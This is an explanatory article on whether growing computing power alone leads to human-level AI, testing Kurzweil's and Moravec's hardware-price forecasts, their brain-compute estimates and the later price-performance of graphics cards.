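# Whether computing power alone leads to human-level AI: Kurzweil's forecast and how it has been tested

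## The claim and three ways to read it

Technology forecasters have long disputed whether computing power alone leads to human-level AI, meaning a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The question is whether such a system would follow if computers kept getting cheaper and faster, without anyone working out how to build it. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, dated human-level AI largely by the price of computing. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in typed conversation, by 2029. He also wrote that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", so the plain yes that many people attribute to him cannot be his whole view. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reproduces the passage on its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. The answer depends largely on which version of the claim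 is meant.

### Algorithms, computing power and its price

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Most problems can be solved by several algorithms, which can differ greatly in how much work they require. The textbook chapter *The Role of Algorithms in Computing* illustrates this with the example of sorting 10 million numbers. Insertion sort places each number in turn among those already sorted, the way many people arrange a hand of cards. In the chapter's example, this takes about 2n² instructions for a list of n numbers. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and then merges the two, which takes about 50 n log₂ n instructions. In the chapter's comparison, insertion sort runs on a computer a thousand times faster than the one running merge sort. The other two combinations in the table can be calculated from the same figures.

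| | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Slow machine (10 million instructions per second) | about 231 days | about 19 minutes |
| Fast machine (10 billion instructions per second) | about 5.6 hours | about 1.2 seconds |

The slow machine with the good method finishes 17 times as fast as the fast machine with the poor one. Changing the method cuts the work by a factor of about 17,000. For a list ten times as long, the factor rises to about 150,000 because n² grows much faster than n log₂ n.

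Both sorting methods are correct, so a fast enough computer can always make up for the inefficiency of the worse one. As the chapter notes, any correct method would do if computers were infinitely fast. The dispute over human-level AI, by contrast, is largely about whether anyone has a correct method to run on faster computers.

In AI, "algorithm" has a broader meaning than it does in sorting. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three technical inputs to an AI system (data, algorithms and computing power) and counts both a model's design and its training procedure as algorithms. Programmers write a modern system's learning procedure, and the system learns its skills from data. A program that learns to translate without hand-written grammar rules therefore does not prove that computing power was enough, because someone had to devise its learning procedure.

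Computing power, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic a machine can do. The usual unit is the FLOP ("floating-point operation"), one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A machine's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), while the work a task takes is a total, in FLOP. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition between nations, likens them to a flow and a stock. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ operations per second, does 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds. The largest AI training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, in its summary of an international report on AI safety. The petaFLOP/s machine would need about 3,200 years to do that much. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "compute" more broadly, to include chips, software and data centres.

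Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the doubling time at one year, and in 1975 he revised it to two. The law describes a manufacturing trend, which may stop, and implies nothing directly about what programs will be able to do. People often use the name loosely for any steady fall in the price of computing. A reviewer of Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, for instance, described it as twice the computer power for the same money every two years.

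Kurzweil extrapolated that looser quantity, which is called price-performance, or computing power per dollar. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he confined Moore's law to the shrinking of components on integrated circuits and said that computing had grown exponentially through four earlier technologies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the number of FLOP a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which means it doubles in a little over two and a half years. Developers can also spend more dollars, so the computing power behind the largest AI projects can grow much faster than price-performance, and the two need separate forecasts.

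### Fast enough to run, or fast enough to train

AI systems use computing power at two stages, training and inference. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US commission on China wrote for Congress, defines training as the process by which a model learns to perform tasks from large datasets, and inference as the use of the trained model on new data. The model learns a set of numbers called parameters. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

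The costs of the two stages are very different. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on how to study the effects of scale, counts about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token that passes forward through a language model. Training takes about 6, because after each forward pass the training procedure also works backwards through the model to correct the parameters. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens. Leaving aside some smaller terms, the sums are:

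- Training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

The petaFLOP/s machine would write the answer in a fifth of a second. It would need about 190 years to train the model.

"Fast enough for human-level AI" has at least two meanings. A forecaster who compares a computer's speed with that of a human brain is estimating the computing power needed to run a mind once somebody has the program. The computing power needed to produce the program, by training or any other search, is a separate quantity and may be many orders of magnitude larger. Writers on this subject often shift from one meaning to the other.

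### The strong, middle and weak claims

The strong claim is that enough computing power produces human-level AI with no further research on algorithms. People who reject this claim write about it more often than people who hold it. In January 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that "some people" thought AI would naturally surpass humans as computing got cheaper. He said they were wrong because nobody understood how general learning works. The novelist and programmer William Hertling (2016) replied that he did not believe anyone knowledgeable about AI argued this.

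Hertling's reply was fair in 2016 but is less obviously fair now. A critical article in Fortune (2025) quotes the motto "scale is all you need" and a May 2022 post in which Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" This is a newer form of the strong claim, held by people who already had a working design and thought that enlarging it would be enough to reach human-level AI. But even de Freitas listed making the models "compute efficient" among the remaining tasks, which is work on algorithms.

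A task would count against the strong claim if ample computing power achieved little on it until a new method arrived. Because a defender can always answer that the machine was still too small, a fair test gives the old method at least as much computing power as the new one needed, and preferably far more. If the old method's results still level off well short of the goal, the obstacle was not a lack of computing power. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes such a plateau. With many techniques of that time for using more computing power on each answer, results stopped improving beyond a certain point, however much was added. A model of the GPT-4 class (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) might therefore have wasted most of a 100,000-fold increase, and it took researchers time to get past the plateau.

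The middle claim is that algorithms are needed, but that they follow reliably once the computing power is available. The roboticist Hans Moravec came close to this claim in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), where he wrote that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. A plausible reason is that cheaper hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and more kinds of experiment, in a given time, as *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out. If researchers find algorithms mostly by trying things, faster machines help them find algorithms sooner as well as run them faster. Kurzweil expected the algorithms to come from studying the brain, but he too thought the software would be ready at about the same time as the hardware.

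The computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote in 2019 that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The sentence is often quoted, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites it. Sutton's sentence fits better here than under the strong claim, where people tend to place it, because it is about methods, which somebody has to find.

The middle claim fails if methods lag behind hardware by decades. Without such a time limit, no delay could disprove the claim that "the algorithms will follow." According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil has this problem. He argues that understanding of the brain is growing fast, but he does not estimate how many years it will take compared with the hardware, so it remains unclear whether the software would be ready in time. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, flatly denied the middle claim in *What Is Artificial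 Intelligence?* (2007). He reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were required, and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come. On that view, hardware price trends cannot be used to predict the date.

The weak claim is that computing power is necessary. Someone who holds only this has no opinion on when the algorithms will come. Hertling defends it with an analogy to flight. The principles of aerodynamics were well understood before the Wright brothers, he argues, and powered flight became possible when engines delivered enough power for their weight. If the Wrights had never flown, someone else would have done so within a few years. (That last step goes beyond necessity and is really the middle claim, applied to aircraft.)

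The weak claim becomes interesting, and possibly false, only when someone specifies how much computing power is needed. Without a number it seems undeniable, since a program has to run on something. Hertling estimated that the processors of 2016 were a million times too slow to simulate a human brain, because the best simulations covered about 1% of a brain at one ten-thousandth of its speed. McCarthy, by contrast, thought the computers of the late 1970s, thirty years before he wrote, were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He wrote that if a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently.

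They differ on whether the brain's computation is a fair guide to what the job requires. Copying a brain cell by cell might take far more computation than doing what the brain does, and Hertling's factor of a million applies to copying. He also mentions people who expect other designs to need roughly as much computation as the brain, but that is an assumption, which McCarthy rejects. Evidence that old hardware could have done the job would refute the weak claim. The obvious way to look for it is to run a new program on an old machine. This test shows what the program needs to run, but not whether anyone could have trained or discovered it without the faster machines that came later.

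The strong and middle claims lead to the same forecast. Under either claim, a forecaster estimates how much computing power is enough, finds the year when it becomes affordable, and expects human-level AI around then. A correct forecast therefore can't show which claim was true. Telling them apart requires looking at what researchers did in the meantime and whether human-level AI would have arrived without their work.

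### Whether it would come suddenly

Whether computing power suffices is a separate question from whether human-level AI would then arrive in a rapid jump, meaning a gain within months that the earlier trend would have placed years later. Exponential growth at a constant rate doesn't imply a jump at any particular moment, because its growth rate is the same at every point. AI Impacts raises this point against Kurzweil's date of about 2045 for the "singularity", his term for a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability. He chose the year when each year's new hardware would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. AI Impacts could not see why the disruption should wait until then, since on his own figures a single year's hardware would already equal all human brains together in the early 2030s.

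A jump therefore needs some further cause. One candidate is a threshold, where a system gains little from extra computing power up to some level and a great deal just beyond it. A pass-or-fail test will also show a sudden change where the underlying ability improved smoothly, so not every apparent threshold is real. The other candidate is a better algorithm that arrives late. If hardware has already grown beyond what existing methods can use, which forecasters call a hardware overhang, the new algorithm has a large effect at once. In the sorting example, a programmer can switch algorithms in an afternoon and reduce the work 17,000-fold, which is equivalent to about 14 doublings of computing power, or 28 years of progress at one doubling every two years. But sorting is an old and well-defined problem, and there is no guarantee that a comparable improvement exists for AI.

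Whether computing power alone is enough is a separate question from whether human-level AI would arrive suddenly. If the strong claim is true and there is no threshold, each increase in computing power should bring some increase in ability, and human-level AI would arrive gradually. The strong claim would fail if human-level AI also needed an algorithm that was discovered late, and such a discovery is one of the better reasons to expect a jump in ability. Someone who thinks hardware alone will never be enough may therefore have more reason to expect a sudden arrival than someone who thinks it will.

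The eight cases below test these claims. They cover the original forecasts, the objection that software lags behind, chess, the growth of language models, old model designs on new hardware, reasoning models, estimates based on evolution, and AI research done by AI.

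## Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts from the price of hardware

Moravec and Kurzweil reached their dates by the same method. Each estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do the work of a human brain. Each then collected figures on how much computing power a fixed sum, usually $1,000, bought in past years, and extended the trend. His forecast was the year in which the trend reached his estimate for the brain.

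If $1,000 buys P operations per second today, matching the brain takes B, and price-performance grows by a factor g each year, then $1,000 will buy enough computing to match the brain in log(B/P) / log(g) years. The logarithm reduces the effect of an error in B, and faster growth reduces it further. If price-performance doubles every year, a brain estimate that is ten times too low makes the date about three years too early. If it grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same mistake makes the date almost nine years too early. The formula dates only the hardware, so a forecaster who wants to date human-level AI needs another reason to expect the software at about the same time. Moravec and Kurzweil offered different reasons.

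### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec became interested in computing power through his work on robots with poor vision. His early machines stopped for up to 15 minutes after every metre to process their camera images, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), and he concluded that they lacked computing power more than clever programming. He liked to say that with enough power, anything can fly. He made the case in a 1976 essay, "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence". *The Compute Theory of Everything*, from the newsletter MBI Deep Dives, credits its title phrase to the researcher Samuel Albanie, who drew on that essay and on Moravec's 1998 paper.

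Moravec made his best-known forecast in *Mind Children* (1988), where he estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second. To find a trend, he spent months in libraries working out how much computing a dollar had bought over the previous hundred years. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), he started with clerks working on paper and continued through mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to the silicon chips of the 1960s. The trend for machines reached his estimate for the brain about 40 years ahead, in 2028.

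The 1998 paper sets out the brain estimate in enough detail to check. Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. His steps were:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina delivers about ten such images a second, or 10 million detections.
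2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the third step. Moravec scaled by volume, but his own neuron counts (100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain) give a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 1 million MIPS, a hundred times less. The 1988 figure is midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Neither ratio is obviously right, and using either one assumes that the rest of the brain does the same sort of work as the retina with about the same efficiency.

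One of Moravec's two checks compared the brain's memory with its speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS (million instructions per second) in his estimate of the brain's speed, the same ratio that computers had kept throughout their history. But Moravec explained that computers kept this ratio because customers want machines that work at a human pace, so it is weak evidence of how much computing thought requires.

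His other check was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so at chess it matched an ordinary computer running at roughly 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and counted the match as support for his figure. But he had no independent measurement of that share, and one third would have sounded about as reasonable if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power.

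Moravec said that 100 million MIPS wouldn't be enough to simulate a brain. That speed allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to imitate a real one. He assumed instead very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so a computer of that speed running a wasteful program would fall short.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

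By 1998 AI had a poor record, and many researchers expected human-level machines to take centuries. Moravec answered that computers in general had become about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the machines available to AI programs had stayed at around 1 MIPS.

The AI pioneers of the 1950s used the largest computers of their day. In the 1960s they worked on machines that cost a few million dollars and ran at a good fraction of a MIPS. Military funding then declined, and the laboratories used the PDP-10, at just under 1 MIPS, for nearly all of the 1970s. In the early 1980s many groups bought a Vax, which provided 1 MIPS for $100,000. A few years later individual researchers got the same speed from a $10,000 workstation, and by 1990 it cost $1,000. Over three decades, AI researchers had used falling prices to save money and to give more people machines, so no single program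 had much more computing power than before.

After 1990 there were no cheaper machines to move to, and the computing power available to a typical AI program rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec linked this increase to programs that could read text and recognise speech, and to robots that drove across country. He also made rough estimates of the power needed for computer vision. One MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 to track a complex grey patch and 100 to follow a road. He expected 1,000 to give a coarse sense of three-dimensional space.

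This evidence suggests that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster hardware, as Moravec claims, but he selected the tasks himself, and processor speed was not the only thing that changed after 1990. His examples also show methods changing along with the machines. When computers ran at 10 MIPS, programs for reading printed text used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, some programs learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the best later ones learned everything that way. Carnegie Mellon's speech recogniser Sphinx II learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings. In each case somebody devised a learning procedure that would have achieved little on slower machines, which supports the middle claim but not the strong one.

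McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's doctorate at Stanford with Tom Binford, drew the opposite conclusion from the same decades, that the machines were already fast enough. Infobae traces this view to the 1955 Dartmouth workshop proposal, which McCarthy co-wrote and which gave artificial intelligence its name. According to the proposal, the obstacle was programmers' inability to write the right program, not a lack of machine power. Moravec laughed at the idea when a journalist put it to him in 2026.

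The older generation thought of intelligence mainly as conscious, abstract reasoning, which looks as if it might fit in a small program. Moravec thought perception and movement, which people do without noticing, made up most of the mind's work, and he had learned from his robots how much arithmetic it takes to process a single image. This led to the observation now called Moravec's paradox, that it is fairly easy to make a computer play chess and very hard to make it do what a one-year-old does without effort.

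On vision at least, Moravec had better evidence than McCarthy, because he could point to programs that worked at one speed and not at another. McCarthy claimed that an efficient program exists but nobody has found it, which is harder to test because no number of successes on large machines can rule it out. The history does count against the practical advice that goes with his view, which is to work on better programs and leave the hardware for later. Researchers followed something like that advice for thirty years, out of necessity and partly, according to Moravec, because they still believed the early machines should have been enough.

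### The hardware date and the robot date

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do the same by 2030. He allowed about fifty years for machines to surpass people in every important way, which points to the late 2030s. People who praise or mock his forecast often confuse this date with the one for the supercomputer. For example, according to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Hans Moravec*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises Moravec as if he had forecast human-level AI by 2010, which was his date for the supercomputer.

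His later statements kept a similar distance between the two. According to the headline of a 1995 Wired article, listed in Elon University's database of predictions, robots would become as smart as people by 2040. In 1998 he expected the hardware to be in cheap machines in the 2020s and in home computers before 2030. In the interview *Hans Moravec* (1998), conducted that November for the website Robot Books, the interviewer said that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and still were, and asked whether this would be like fusion power. He asked for patience and said that fusion now looked only ten years away.

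Between his book and his 1998 paper, Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold, but his date for affordable hardware hardly moved because computers were improving faster than before. He reported that their doubling time had fallen from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. His date for the robots did slip, by perhaps a decade. He expected them ten or more years after the hardware, so he plainly didn't believe that hardware alone would produce them. He gave no calculation for that interval.

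In July 2026 New York magazine published a profile of Moravec by Dan Kagan-Kans. Moravec was seriously ill and spent much of his day talking to ChatGPT on a tablet. According to Infobae's Spanish account of the article, when asked whether his 1988 prediction still held, he said that things were more or less on course and that it would not take much longer.

Moravec also conceded that he had made an important mistake in expecting engineers to build advanced AI from hand-designed modules, each for a particular ability. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton was working on neural networks, which learn their abilities from data, a few metres from Moravec's office at Carnegie Mellon. Moravec thought this research was a dead end. He told Kagan-Kans that he would never have guessed that Hinton's silly ideas could pass the Turing test overnight.

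Kagan-Kans judged that Moravec's method does not hold up, because the brain estimate was doubtful and computing power grew unevenly after 1988, but called the emphasis on computing power brilliant and said the prediction hit the target. It seems premature to say the prediction hit the target, since the crossing date was 2028 and the robots were due a decade after that. Moravec's mistake about neural networks is more informative, because he picked the right quantity to watch while being wrong about which algorithm would use it. This is to be expected if the middle claim is true and many researchers are trying different methods, since a forecaster then needs only one method to succeed and does not have to know which. It also means Moravec had no way of knowing in 1988 that any of them would succeed.

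### Kurzweil's curve

In 1991, Kurzweil told Computerworld that a gradual revolution in price and performance would make it practical to handle speech, pictures and much else digitally. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil's 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* revisits the interview. Kurzweil's later forecasts quantify this improvement and assume faster growth than Moravec's.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. On the scale he used, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, but the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

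He derived the pattern from a small model, which he restated in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

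The solution is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added that the money the world spends on computing, N, also grows exponentially, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to N × V. With these additions, the growth rate rises over time and the curve becomes a double exponential. W covers knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil lists a faster algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, among the innovations that raise V, but no variable represents knowledge of how to build a mind, so the model can predict only that computing will become cheaper.

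The formula he fitted to the data gives calculations per second for $1,000 in any year:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure, mainly because Kurzweil counted activity in the connections, while Moravec counted what a useful program would have to compute. In 2005 Kurzweil lowered his estimate to 10¹⁶ for what he called functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does. He thought that reproducing the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹.

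Kurzweil's date for brain-level computing at $1,000 changed slightly between publications. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) it was 2019. The 2001 essay gives two dates for reaching 2 × 10¹⁶, "around 2020" in the main text and "around the year 2023" in a list of results from the formula. Only the later date agrees with the formula, which gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for 2020, roughly an eighteenth of the requirement. The 2005 appendix keeps 2023 and halves the requirement, which improves the fit because the formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for that year.

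Kurzweil wrote that even errors of orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move the date by relatively few years. That is true on his curve, where the formula reaches 10¹⁹, the figure for detailed simulation, in about 2031, only eight years after 10¹⁶. But it depends entirely on the growth rate, which in his formula is more than a doubling every year in the 2020s. At the rate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites, a factor of 1.3 a year, the same thousandfold increase takes 26 years.

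### Where the software was to come from

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that reaching the computing capacity of the brain "will not automatically produce human levels of capability", and that the hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In 2005 he repeated that phrase and added that understanding the software of intelligence is "even more critical", as quoted by AI Impacts. He therefore rejected the claim that computing power alone is enough at least twice in print, in the works that people most often cite for it.

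Kurzweil's main plan for getting the software was to copy it from the brain. The crudest technique in the 2001 essay is to freeze a brain, cut it into very thin layers and record every neuron and connection in each. He mentioned a plan by Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon to scan the nervous system of a mouse at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres. Scanners that work from outside the skull were improving too. He thought the most practical approach would be to scan from inside, with billions of robots the size of blood cells travelling through the capillaries of a living brain.

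Kurzweil argued that scientists would understand the brain by the time his forecast required, because brain science was also advancing exponentially. According to AI Impacts, he said that the resolution of scanning tools and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, and that working models follow soon after the data. The last claim is the weakest, because better resolution lets scientists see more of the brain, but even a complete wiring diagram may not explain how the circuit works. Jaron Lanier and Paul Allen criticized this part of the forecast, and Allen disputed that understanding grows exponentially at all.

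Kurzweil's own schedule also has a timing problem. He expected a machine that passes for human by 2029 and viable scanning robots by 2030. If the robots were the most practical way of capturing the necessary detail, their results would come too late, and less capable techniques would have to supply it.

In the same essay, Kurzweil also suggested, more briefly, training massively parallel neural networks, in combination with other methods, to understand written language, and then having computers read all of the world's literature. He expected computers to be able to read with understanding by the second decade of the century. This plan resembles the way large language models were later developed. But he called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario", so he can't claim full credit for predicting the route researchers took. Like Moravec, he was right about the general direction of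 hardware but favoured a different method.

### The bet on 2029 and the steps to 2045

In 2002 Kurzweil made a public bet on his forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet against it. They made the bet through the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, and the $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

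Under the two men's rules for the bet, three judges each interview four candidates, one machine and three people, for two hours apiece by typed messages. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. This test is far harder than a few minutes of chat. Moravec spoke in 2026 of neural networks passing the Turing test, but he was not describing the test in the bet, which remains open until 2029.

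Kurzweil has held to his dates for a long time. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he still expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The later date comes from a separate piece of arithmetic, which AI Impacts reconstructed from the 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. By 2030 the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000.
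3. Each year's new hardware therefore adds at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, about the capacity of all living human brains (10 billion brains at 10¹⁶ each).
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶. A year's new hardware then has a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil calls the result a singularity.

AI Impacts doubted that a billion is the right threshold and also found smaller gaps in these steps. Kurzweil compares a flow, the hardware made in one year, with a stock, all the brains alive, although the error is small if computers last only a few years. He also argues that machines will do better than brains because they are more accurate and can always run at full capacity, but those advantages don't establish that machines will do better overall.

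To get from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, price-performance has to rise a billionfold in about 13 years, doubling every five months. Kurzweil's own formula gives slower growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he dates 10²⁶ for $1,000 to around 2049, after the singularity that this computing power is supposed to bring about. A four-year difference matters little to a forecast of this kind, but it suggests that the 2045 date is less precise than the arithmetic makes it look.

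Kurzweil forecast continuous growth. He wrote in 2001 that, mathematically, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite even at the singularity, which would look like a break only to people whose own intelligence had not changed. In the 2005 appendix he went through equations that reach infinity at a definite date, such as one in which knowledge grows in proportion to the square of existing knowledge. He set them aside because infinite knowledge is hard to reconcile with finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted a double exponential. He expected a machine at human level to "soar past" it, since machines can copy what they learn to one another and run much faster than neurons, but his dates put the singularity 16 years after a machine passes the Turing test.

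Moravec also expected gradual progress. In 1998 he compared computing to water rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and memorisation were already underwater, the water was reaching chess and theorem-proving, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination stood on the peaks. His account of the 1-MIPS decades, however, describes something closer to a jump. A field that has gone without computing power already available elsewhere can catch up quickly once someone pays for it, and its progress outpaces the general hardware trend until it has caught up.

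### What $1,000 buys

The hardware forecasts are now old enough to check. Graphics processors offer the most raw arithmetic per dollar. They do many calculations in parallel, which is why AI developers use them. Nvidia launched its RTX 5080 card in January 2025 at a list price of $999. Its published specifications list about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at standard (32-bit) precision.

The same card is much faster with coarser numbers. Nvidia advertises about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. That figure is doubled to count calculations the chip can skip when half of the numbers in a model are zero. Without the doubling, it is about 9 × 10¹⁴. The card also needs a computer around it, which adds several hundred dollars, but inflation roughly offsets this, since $1,000 at the time of Kurzweil's essay was worth about $1,800 in 2025.

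Joseph Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), reviews the evidence and gives a more careful estimate. His main method counts the signals that cross the brain's synapses each second and allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. An average neuron seems to fire about once a second or less, so these signals are much rarer than Kurzweil supposed when he assumed 200 calculations a second in every connection. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

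The table compares the card with these estimates. It treats a calculation, an instruction and a FLOP as equivalent, which is only roughly right.

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | $1,000 card, standard precision | $1,000 card, 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988; low end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ | about 6 times enough | about 90 times enough |
| Moravec 1998 | 10¹⁴ | about half | about 9 times enough |
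| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" | 10¹⁵ | about 1/18 | about 9/10 |
| Kurzweil 2005 | 10¹⁶ | about 1/180 | about 1/11 |
| High end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | about 1/1,800 | about 1/110 |
| Kurzweil 2005, detailed simulation | 10¹⁹ | about 1/180,000 | about 1/11,000 |

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. A $699 graphics card passed his 1988 figure in 2017, more than a decade before his date for a personal computer. At standard precision, the 2025 card is within a factor of two of his 1998 figure, and a $1,000 card should reach it around 2027 if price-performance keeps growing by a factor of 1.3 a year. At low precision, the 2025 card has already passed it. Low precision seems a fair basis for comparison, because he was estimating the computation efficient programs do on camera images and allowed each synapse one byte (8 bits). On 8-bit numbers, the card runs at about half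 its 4-bit speed, which is still more than four times his 1998 figure.

Kurzweil's forecast of 10¹⁶ for 2023 failed on either measure. The card, released in 2025, falls short by a factor of 11 with 4-bit numbers and 180 with standard ones. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, it would reach his figure about 9 years after 2025 with 4-bit numbers and 20 years after with standard ones. His forecast would then have been about one decade too early by the first measure and more than two by the second. There's no agreed way to settle which precision corresponds to a brain. Signals between neurons are noisy, which favours coarse numbers. But a 4-bit operation does less work than a 32-bit one, so forecasters who count them as equal are partly measuring a change in units rather than better hardware.

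According to a note in the essay, Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards assume the kind of calculations neural networks use, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. If the note applies to the 2023 date, he was forecasting only about 10¹⁴ ordinary calculations per second for $1,000, and the card delivers a bit more than half of that. The card is only 16 times faster at 4-bit calculations, which suit neural networks, than at ordinary 32-bit ones. On this reading, this smaller-than-expected discount explains most of the elevenfold miss. His growth rate is a bigger problem, because the formula gives about 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2026, and the gap between the curve and actual prices widens every year.

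Moravec's forecast also failed on memory, and by a wider margin. He insisted that programs need memory in proportion to speed, and he estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about a six-thousandth of that. Chips of this kind are nowhere near the ratio of one megabyte per MIPS that he used to check his estimate of the brain's speed. A mind may need far less memory than he supposed, but then his speed estimate would lose one of its two checks.

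Supercomputers reached the brain's estimated speed much sooner. Kurzweil expected one to do so by 2010, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and IBM's Sequoia, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, reached that peak speed in 2012. No human-level AI followed in the next few years, so speed was not enough by itself. Moravec had argued in 1998 that nobody would tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when millions of people are available for hire. That explains why nobody ran a human-level program on Sequoia, but it doesn't show that anyone had such a program.

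A better defense of computing power is that producing a mind may take far more computation than running one. Sequoia, running at peak speed for a year, would have done about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the 10²⁶ that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025. Kurzweil based his dates on the speed of a finished brain and did not estimate the computation needed for training. Moravec did consider training. He expected computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, to learn from large sets of examples and pass the results on to every copy. By his figures, such a machine would do about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, about a thirtieth as many as those training runs, and he did not explain why a factor of 1,000 should be enough.

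## The software objection and the attempt to copy the brain

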